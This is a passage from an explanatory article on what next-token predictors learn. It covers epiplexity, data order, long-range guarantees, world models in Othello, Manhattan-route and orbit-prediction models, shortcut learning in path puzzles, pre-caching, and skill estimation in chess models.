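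The computation needed to get there grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if the network tried all 2^*h* candidates and eliminated those that contradict the cells it had already seen. The loss curves fit that strategy, but they don't prove that the network uses it. Estimated epiplexity also rose as the researchers hid more cells. With five hidden cells there are 32 candidates, which a small network can apparently handle. With 30 there would be about a billion, and a network using this strategy would presumably fail.

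Some hidden information is much easier to recover. In another experiment, a program generated a random table for eight symbols, with each row giving the probabilities of what follows one symbol. It then used the table to generate a Markov chain, a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before, with a length of 512 symbols. The model received the table with *h* rows missing and then had to predict the sequence.

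The model can read the probabilities from the table if the current symbol's row is visible, but otherwise it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. For example, if B has followed A fifteen times out of twenty, B will probably follow the next A. The generating program has no such estimation step because it only looks up the probabilities.

When some rows were visible and others missing, the trained network's loss matched the theoretical minimum for a predictor that both uses the table and estimates. The loss curve suggests that the network learned to use the table before it learned to estimate. Estimated epiplexity was higher with one to seven missing rows than with none or all eight, when one method is enough. This is the clearest case in the study of a model learning something that the generating program doesn't do, because the losses attainable with and without estimation are known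 and the network reached the lower one.

Finzi and colleagues suspect that the best predictor that can run in a fixed amount of time may be longer than the program that generated its data, with no general limit on how much longer, even if the predictor has more time than the program. They reason that no single efficient method is likely to reverse every program, so each new way of hiding information may require a new way of recovering it. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

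### When the exact program is too slow

A limited predictor may also have to learn more than the generating program contains when nothing is hidden. In another experiment, models saw a complete row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Since the starting row determines the answer, a predictor with unlimited computing power would have no loss at all under any rule. The results for three rules were very different:

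- Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, and the whole row has simply moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Under Rule 30, the models made no progress. The outcome looked random to them, with maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity.
- Under Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased. Some of the outcome still looked random, but estimated epiplexity was high.

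Any two of these rules differ in at most four of their eight entries, so the length of the generating program is almost no help in estimating how much there is to learn.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A predictor without enough computing power to calculate every step could learn to recognise these patterns and work out how fast they move and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes longer to describe than the rule but is quicker to use. To see when learning it is worthwhile, Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of model on a 64-step version of the task. One predicted the final row directly, and the other wrote out every fourth row along the way.

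With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew as the budget increased. Beyond a certain budget, the model that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. This model had probably learned the short, exact rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. Writing out only every eighth row, or fewer, gave no advantage. The researchers infer from these curves that the direct models had learned about moving patterns, but they didn't find representations of such patterns inside the networks.

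More computing power therefore reduced the amount of structure worth learning. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual and expect that, for natural data and realistic computing limits, more computation will reveal more structure. They see a similar trade-off in chess. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but it would take far too long. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, plays extremely well in reasonable time, but its network has tens of millions of parameters.

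A predictor may still have something to learn when exact prediction is hopeless. The Lorenz equations describe a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Researchers trained a language model to predict the system's state so far ahead that being given the starting state made almost no difference to the model's loss. The model still learned roughly where the system tends to be, which is a butterfly-shaped distribution.

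### The order of the data

In Shannon's theory, the total information in two pieces of data doesn't depend on which comes first:

*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*X* | *Y*)

The equation *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*X* | *Y*), where *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*, need not hold for a predictor with limited computing power. Let *X* be a random string of length *n* and let *Y* = *f*(*X*), where *f* is a one-way function that matches strings of length *n* one to one. Calculating *Y* from *X* is easy, but recovering *X* from *Y* is hard. Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy is higher when *Y* is predicted before *X*, and that the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large enough.

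They saw such a gap in practice with eight steps of Rule 30, which mathematicians believe is hard to reverse. A transformer trained to predict the later row from the earlier one reached the lowest possible loss, but one trained to predict the earlier row from the later one never did. The list of products and their prime factors has the same asymmetry.

The researchers then tested the effect of order on game records from Lichess, an online chess site. They arranged each game in two ways, once with the moves before the final board position and once with the position before the moves. When the moves come first, the model can work out the final position by playing through them. When the position comes first, the model has to predict a sequence of moves that ends there, so training rewards it for working out how the pieces could have reached their squares.

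Putting the board first raised both the loss and the estimated epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, where the models probably learned only surface statistics that don't depend on the order. So when two models are trained on the same games, the one with the higher loss may have learned more. Losses are comparable only when the models predict the same data in the same order.

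To test whether the extra structure is useful for anything else, the researchers further trained models with 10 million parameters from each arrangement on 50,000 examples of two other tasks. The two models did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much. It may have learned a better representation of the board, as the researchers suggest. Some of its advantage may also come from familiarity with the format, since the judging task puts the board at the start of the text, as this model's earlier training did.

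### How much structure there is in text

Finzi and colleagues applied the same method to natural data, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. They found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games, and the least in CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and little in random or endlessly repeating strings.

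For larger datasets, the researchers use published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how loss falls as models and datasets grow. For a trillion tokens of text and a very large amount of computing power, they estimate about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes, and roughly 330 gigabytes of time-bounded entropy. These estimates rely on the rougher loss-curve method, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of data than as measurements. They still suggest that most of a language model's remaining loss comes from details it can't predict, and that there is still a great deal of structure for it to learn.

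Text may therefore be good training material partly because it contains so much structure. Finzi and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which an algorithm favoured the parts of a dataset where loss was falling fastest. A model trained this way did better on a set of other tasks than one trained on the usual mixture, and its training data had higher estimated epiplexity. This fits their account, but one comparison can't show that higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

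Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in bits, but doesn't identify which abilities those bits encode. A million bits could encode grammar, arithmetic or bus timetables, and only some of that would help with a given new task. Epiplexity also doesn't measure competence. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models could reach the same loss as smaller ones with shorter descriptions, so a model that has absorbed fewer bits may predict just as well.

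### What low loss guarantees about longer passages

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, minimising next-token loss keeps a model from producing nonsense over a whole sentence, even though it is trained to predict only one token at a time. Cao and Vempala consider tests that read the beginning of a real document and the next *k* tokens, taken from either the document or the model, and answer yes or no. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it answers yes in the two cases, averaged over documents and positions. If a test for mismatched brackets flags 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.1.

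The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward an internal state. The developer first chooses a window of *k* tokens, a limit on the size and running time of the tests, and a small number ε. The developer can then minimise next-token loss at just two network sizes and, with probability at least 0.9, obtain a model against which no test within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The model's size grows only polynomially with *k*, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

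The proof turns any successful test into a way of improving the model. Suppose a test has advantage α. We can make the continuations it flags less likely by multiplying their probabilities by *e*^−α, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Doing this for successive blocks of *k* tokens lowers the loss, measured with natural logarithms, by at least α²/(4*k*) per token. With α = 0.1 and *k* = 10, that is 0.00025. A slightly larger network with the test built in can make this correction. So if the best slightly larger network doesn't achieve such an improvement, no test with advantage α exists, and the developer doesn't need to search for one.

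A model that treats all *V* tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely has a loss of log *V*, so increasing the model's size can lower the loss by ε²/4*k* at most 4*k* log *V* / ε² times. If the developer picks the starting size at random from ten times that many possibilities, there is at least a 90% chance that the next increase won't lower the loss by that much, in which case the developer can stop after comparing two sizes.

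The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of each size. Real training adjusts the parameters step by step and may end with a much higher loss. The theorem concerns the loss on the true distribution of documents, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text a developer would need to approximate that loss. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, which most current language models use.

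Computing time is a more serious limitation. To apply the correction, the larger network goes through every possible continuation of *k* tokens. Even with two symbols, there are more than a million continuations of length 20, and the proof may need to stack many corrections. The model that the proof guarantees is therefore small but may be extremely slow.

Factoring shows why this may be unavoidable. A small test can check a list of prime factors by multiplying them and confirming that each is prime. The theorem guarantees a network of moderate size that usually passes the test, but the network may take exponential time to find the factors. Cao and Vempala also show that if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient next-token predictor can reproduce such text, even though the text is easy to write.

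Because the advantage is an average, the guarantee can miss rare failures. If ε is 0.01, a model could get every factorisation wrong and still meet the standard, as long as factorisations appear in fewer than one window in a hundred. The model must also match the training text, including its mistakes. If that text consists of correct derivations that a small test can check, the model will usually write correct derivations of up to *k* tokens. But if a third of the derivations contain an error, a model that almost never makes errors would fail, because a test could distinguish its derivations from those in the training text.

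The tests use only what a model writes. One network might continue a chess game plausibly by tracking the pieces, and another by combining thousands of rules about which moves tend to follow which. If no test within the limits can distinguish either network's moves from real ones, the theorem applies equally to both.

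## Whether predictors learn the process behind the data or a shortcut

Researchers test whether predictors learn the process behind the data by training them on data from processes that the researchers fully understand, such as board games, street maps and orbits. To find out whether a network tracks the pieces in a game or has only learned which moves are typical, for example, they look inside it or give it a task on which the two kinds of network would behave differently.

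### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start occupied. The researchers gave the model no description of the rules or the shape of the board.

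A list of Othello moves records where players placed their discs, but not the resulting board. If Black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 turns black. If White answers on C4, the black disc on D4 turns white. The list is then "C5 C4", which includes neither D4 nor D5, though the next legal moves depend on the discs on both squares.

The researchers trained the model on 20 million generated games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the same network before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers left out every game that opened on C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on games outside the training data was still only 0.02%.

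They then tested whether the board could be read from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They used probes, small classifiers that take these activations and predict whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later found that linear probes also work if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white.

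An accurate probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the model finish its computation. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had kept predicting for the original board. The method worked just as well on 1,000 altered boards that can't arise in legal play, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like a board to choose moves.

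Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Street maps that fail on detours

In some games, a model can almost always predict a legal move without keeping track of the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A move is legal as long as its column has room. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions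 can allow the same moves for several hundred turns, so a test may need long continuations to tell whether a model distinguishes them.

Two tests build on this idea. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

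They applied these tests to models of Manhattan, whose street network they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a trip's start and destination, based on real taxi rides, followed by directions such as north or east. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

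All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and probes found the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first model produced the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of places that were not in its training data. The results were worse on the new tests. For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced each of the model's turns with a random legal one 10% of the time, and the model had to reach the destination from there.

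| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Some of these failures result from the training objective. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would have low distinction recall, because it gives almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. A detour also puts the model on streets that no efficient driver would use for that trip. The random-walk model is a fairer test, because its training data contained every kind of legal route. It handled detours well but still failed the compression test half the time.

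The compression test is strict, since a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations counts as failure. If each continuation has 40 turns, a model with one disagreement per 2,000 turns would fail about 45% of the time. But scattered errors don't seem to fully explain the failures. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, the map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

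The same tests gave opposite results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on 20 million random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. The other, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games, scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's choices, the first still completed 97% of games legally, and the second only 5%. In expert games, the route to a board also carries information about the players, and therefore about what they will do next, so a predictor can benefit from treating two routes to the same board differently. Some models trained on chess games do track the players' skill.

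The researchers also tested eight language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 on compression, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton explained those ellipses by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn the force that explains them.

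They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a model which already represented masses, distances and velocities should need few examples, because force is a simple function of these:

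*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The model received the true force at 1% of the observations of our solar system and predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for formulas that summarise its predictions. On five samples of systems, the program found five different laws, none resembling Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)). The program found the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

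That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simple method was given the planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from the orbit. A light planet and one a thousand times heavier follow practically the same orbit. But the researchers supplied two force values for each test system, which would be enough to work out the missing constant. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, from whose motion both masses can be inferred, and again got a nonsensical law. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter. The negative result therefore seems sound for this model.

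A smaller test used three advanced language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most results were poor. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much more capable models have appeared since.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned models to predict the labels from 100 examples, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained models tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the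 whole board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, but even the incorrect boards frequently had exactly the right set of legal moves.

Othello training still helped with more natural questions about the board. A transformer trained on Othello could be fine-tuned to say which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. The model had apparently learned a good deal about the board, most reliably the parts that determine the next move.

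In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to two features of the set-up. One is that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring intervals are no more similar than those of distant ones. Even after training, the best linear probe for a planet's coordinates reached an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. With positions this imprecise, the model can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

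The other feature is how many past positions the model can use. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as plain numbers. When a model could use 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probe recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

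A standard approximation in physics explains why two positions lead to forces. If time advances in small steps of length Δ*t*, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration.

Without any force, the planet would move in a straight line at constant speed, and the first two terms would give the answer. The model therefore only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model with a long record of positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

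The models with the longer record also made better predictions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would therefore get one that uses Kepler's method rather than Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that only Newton's method would carry over to radically different situations, but they didn't test this.

### A path-finding task where the answer gives the plan away

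With orbits, the shortcut predicts as well as the process does. A shortcut can also keep a model from learning something that it needs for accurate prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, demonstrates this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead outwards from a starting point, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. It sees all the connections in scrambled order. Suppose they form two paths:

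- start → 12 → 50 → 9
- start → 7 → 31 → 4

If the goal is 9, the answer is 12, 50, 9. A person would probably work backwards from 9, since only one connection leads into each point.

In training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 50, it only has to find the connection that begins with 12. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only for the first point, 12, because the start has two connections and the answer so far doesn't show which to take.

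Following connections from one point to the next removes most of the log loss, so planning can reduce it only a little further. In a puzzle with five paths of four points each and 100 possible labels for the points, a model that guesses among all the labels has a loss of 6.6 bits per point, or 26.6 bits per answer. A model that follows connections has a loss of only log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, per answer, all on the first point, where it guesses among the five paths.

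Those 2.3 bits are also very hard to learn. To find the first point, the model has to trace the path back through several look-ups, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary point. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, for example, training would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the search takes time exponential in the number of steps. The model could learn the individual look-ups from the later points if it had to produce them without seeing the earlier ones, but it learns nothing more from them once the cheat predicts them perfectly.

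The experimental results fit this argument. The researchers trained transformers of two sizes and a network with a different architecture, Mamba, on 200,000 puzzles. The models learned to solve every training puzzle, but on new puzzles of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a wrong first point, the models followed the path from that point to its end almost every time.

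Models trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, solved new puzzles well, so these networks can carry out the necessary look-ups and learn them from data. Hiding the earlier points of the answer during training also worked, but only on some of the easier puzzles. Other researchers have tried predicting several tokens at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that this can itself introduce illegal shortcuts.

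People often object to next-token prediction because errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Such a model still predicts each token well, so a program that checks the model's work and backtracks could correct its errors. The failure in the path puzzle is different because the model never learns to predict the first token, so it has no plan for such a program to correct.

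The failure depends on details of the set-up. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that two alternative training methods did worse on a fixed set of 200,000 puzzles than in earlier work, where every batch contained new puzzles. How a model receives the map matters even more. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise a single enormous map of the same star-like shape, one connection at a time, and also trained it on complete paths to some of the endpoints. The model could then find paths to the other endpoints, even though it had to produce each path's first point before the rest.

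Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of the points form a kind of map, rather than a simple list of connections. Points on the same path are close together on this map even if they never appeared side by side in training. The model can then find the first point in roughly one step, by choosing the neighbour of the start that is closest to the goal. As the paper's title says, nobody fully understands why training produces such a map when a list would fit the data just as well.

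### How later tokens shape earlier computation

In Othello, many squares make no difference to the next legal move, and yet probes can recover them better than chance. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn explain why in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They distinguish three ways in which training can create a feature, meaning a piece of information that the model represents at some position in a text:

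- Direct learning occurs when the feature helps predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching occurs when the feature helps predict a later token. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to fetch information from earlier positions, and the error on a later token can travel back along the same route.
- Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute something that is useful at one position, it tends to compute it at the others too.

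These correspond to three parts of the gradient, the list of numbers that tells training how to change each weight. Pick a position *i* and a layer of the network, and call the activations there *r*. Let *L*ⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, and let *L*ⱼ′ be the same loss when the calculation treats *r* as a constant, so that no part of the gradient passes through it. Then

direct = ∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ᵢ′

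pre-cached = Σ (∇*L*ⱼ − ∇*L*ⱼ′), over all positions *j* other than *i*

shared = Σ ∇*L*ⱼ′, over all positions *j*

The terms with a prime cancel when the three parts are added, which leaves the whole gradient, Σ ∇*L*ⱼ.

A network with a single weight *w* shows how this works. At position 1 the input is 1, and the network computes *r* = *w* and predicts *r*. At position 2 the input is 2, and the network uses attention to fetch *r* and predicts 2*w* + *r*. The right answers are 0 and 3, the loss is half the squared error, and *w* is currently 0. The first prediction is correct, so the direct part of the gradient is 0. The second is too low by 3, so it contributes −3 × 1 = −3 through *r* (the pre-cached part) and −3 × 2 = −6 through the calculation at position 2 (the shared part). The total is −9, so training increases *w*. This changes the value of *r* computed at position 1, which improves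 the later prediction but makes the first one slightly worse.

This kind of training rewards a model for pre-caching, or preparing information for later predictions, but gives it no reason to steer the text. The next words are the same whatever the model predicts, so it can't lower its loss by making the text easier to continue.

Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model, then retrained it from the same starting weights on the same data. At each step they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the model's representation of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals.

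| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning doesn't clearly help the model represent squares that don't affect the next move, and probes recover those squares less accurately. The other two parts still help, mostly circuit sharing. This explains both sides of the dispute about Othello-GPT. The model represents the whole board, as Li and colleagues found, but it blurs the differences between boards that allow the same next moves, as Vafa and colleagues found.

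To test how much pre-caching matters for language, Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In some models, they blocked pre-caching by stopping the gradient from later tokens to earlier positions. The loss was 3.29 with the block and 2.53 without it. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 27 and 13. Probes for grammatical features, such as parts of speech, worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax apparently doesn't require pre-caching. One feature, how far into the story a passage comes, did depend on pre-caching, which began to help partway through training.

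Many ordinary operations in a transformer take two steps, in which one layer prepares something for a later layer to fetch, so the difference in loss doesn't measure the value of planning a story. In one of the researchers' toy tasks, a model had to find the token that most often came after the letter A. That requires marking each token that follows an A, which doesn't help predict the next token at that point. The models couldn't learn the task with pre-caching blocked, even though it requires only a kind of memory for what followed each A, and no planning.

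For Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, repeating the training would have cost too much. The researchers instead removed one feature at a time from the version with 2 billion parameters and measured how much its predictions changed:

*Q* = total change in predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 bits and later predictions by 0.5 bits in total, *Q* is 5. A high *Q* suggests that pre-caching matters more for the feature than direct learning, at least near the end of training. Features related to code and other formal material were more likely than others to have a very high or very low *Q*. Artificially strengthening features with a high *Q* made the model produce more code and punctuation.

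### Planned rhymes and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often infer something about later tokens from a model's activations before the model reaches them. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2024. The model may compute information specifically for later use, which they called pre-caching, or the features that help predict the next token may also help with later ones, which they called breadcrumbs. In a recipe, for example, a feature for baking makes "flour" more likely now and "oven" more likely two sentences later, even if the model does nothing to prepare for "oven".

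The best-known evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word. The chosen word therefore influenced the words before it, which is a reasonable definition of planning.

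Rofin and colleagues found support for the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2. They trained a linear map on the model's activations to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which features the map relied on. It relied more on features with low values of *Q*, whereas pre-caching would have led it to rely more on features with high values. Most of the map's ability to predict later tokens therefore seems to have come from features that were useful for predicting the next one.

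These findings are compatible. The Gemma experiment measured an average across many features and a broad collection of text, over short distances. Couplets are a tiny part of such text, so a plan for one rhyme would hardly affect the average. Gemma 2 was also a small model, and Wu and colleagues found more pre-caching in larger ones. The Anthropic experiment shows that a trained model plans in some poems, but not which part of the gradient produced this planning. Direct learning may have contributed, because a poet who has settled on "rabbit" chooses the preceding words to fit it, and a predictor that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better.

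### Which outcome to expect

A model is more likely to learn the underlying process when its training data are too varied to predict with a collection of narrower rules. Someone who has memorised the popular Othello openings can predict much of a championship game but almost nothing of a random one. The evidence for this is confounded by size, because the more varied datasets were also much larger. The experiments used about 180 times as many random Othello games as championship games, and about 30 times as many random walks through Manhattan as shortest routes. Training on equal numbers of each would show how much of the difference in results is due to variety.

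Varied training data doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut if the shortcut works on every example. In the simulated solar systems, planets didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and Newton's law couldn't improve the predictions of a model that fitted ellipses. This shortcut would no longer work if the planets were heavy enough to disturb one another's orbits. Neither Vafa's team nor Liu's trained a transformer on such systems, so we don't know whether it would learn about forces or find some other approximation.

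Even when no shortcut works, training has to be able to reach the solution gradually. A model that has narrowed the rhyming word down to ten candidates predicts the end of the line better than one that hasn't noticed the rhyme. In the path puzzle, tracing the path halfway back from the goal doesn't improve the guess at the first point. Planning should therefore be much easier to learn from verse than from these puzzles.

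Writing out the intermediate steps can make such a problem learnable. If each training example gave the path backwards before the answer, every token would follow from a single look-up. Some human writing, such as a worked sum in a textbook, shows these steps, but a published proof often doesn't. It may open with an odd-looking definition whose purpose becomes clear only ten pages later, and leave out the week the author spent finding it.

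## Predicting writers and players of different skill

Web pages and chess games come from millions of people who differ in what they know and how often they make mistakes, whereas every orbit in a simulated solar system follows the same law. The next word or move depends on who is writing or playing, so a predictor does better if it can infer who that person is and how skilled they are. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky calls this a hard inference problem, and guesses that identifying a speaker precisely enough to predict a nonsense word takes noticeably more mental work than saying the word.

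### Estimating a player's skill from the moves

Suppose that half the games in a collection are by strong players, who find the best move 90% of the time, and half are by weak players, who find it 40% of the time. A predictor that knows nothing else about a game minimises its expected loss by giving the best move a probability of

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.65.

The moves so far are evidence about the player. Weak players miss the best move 60% of the time and strong players 10%, so each miss multiplies the odds of a weak player by six. Each best move multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. After two misses and one best move, the odds are 6 × 6 × 4/9 = 16 to 1. If one of the misses was a blunder that strong players hardly ever make, a weak player might be 95% likely. The predictor then gives the next best move a probability of

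0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.425.

Training rewards this inference. If we consider only whether each move is the best one, a predictor that always gives the best move a 65% probability has an average loss of 0.93 bits per move, while one that uses the right probability for each kind of player has a loss of 0.72. Training also penalises a predictor that treats everyone as strong. In a weak player's games, giving the best move a 90% probability leads to an average loss of 2.05 bits per move, compared with 0.97 for a 40% probability.

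A predictor that outputs 42.5% may represent which move is best and how often weak players find it, or it may only have learned which moves weak players tend to play. The output is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network, or change its estimate of the player's skill and see whether it plays better.

### Raising the skill estimate in a chess model

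In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on 16 million Lichess games, using only the written moves, one character at a time. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy.

The model never received the players' Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The trained model had apparently learned to estimate skill because this helps predict moves.

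To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations while the model played. The opponent was the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. The table gives the larger model's win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

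| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

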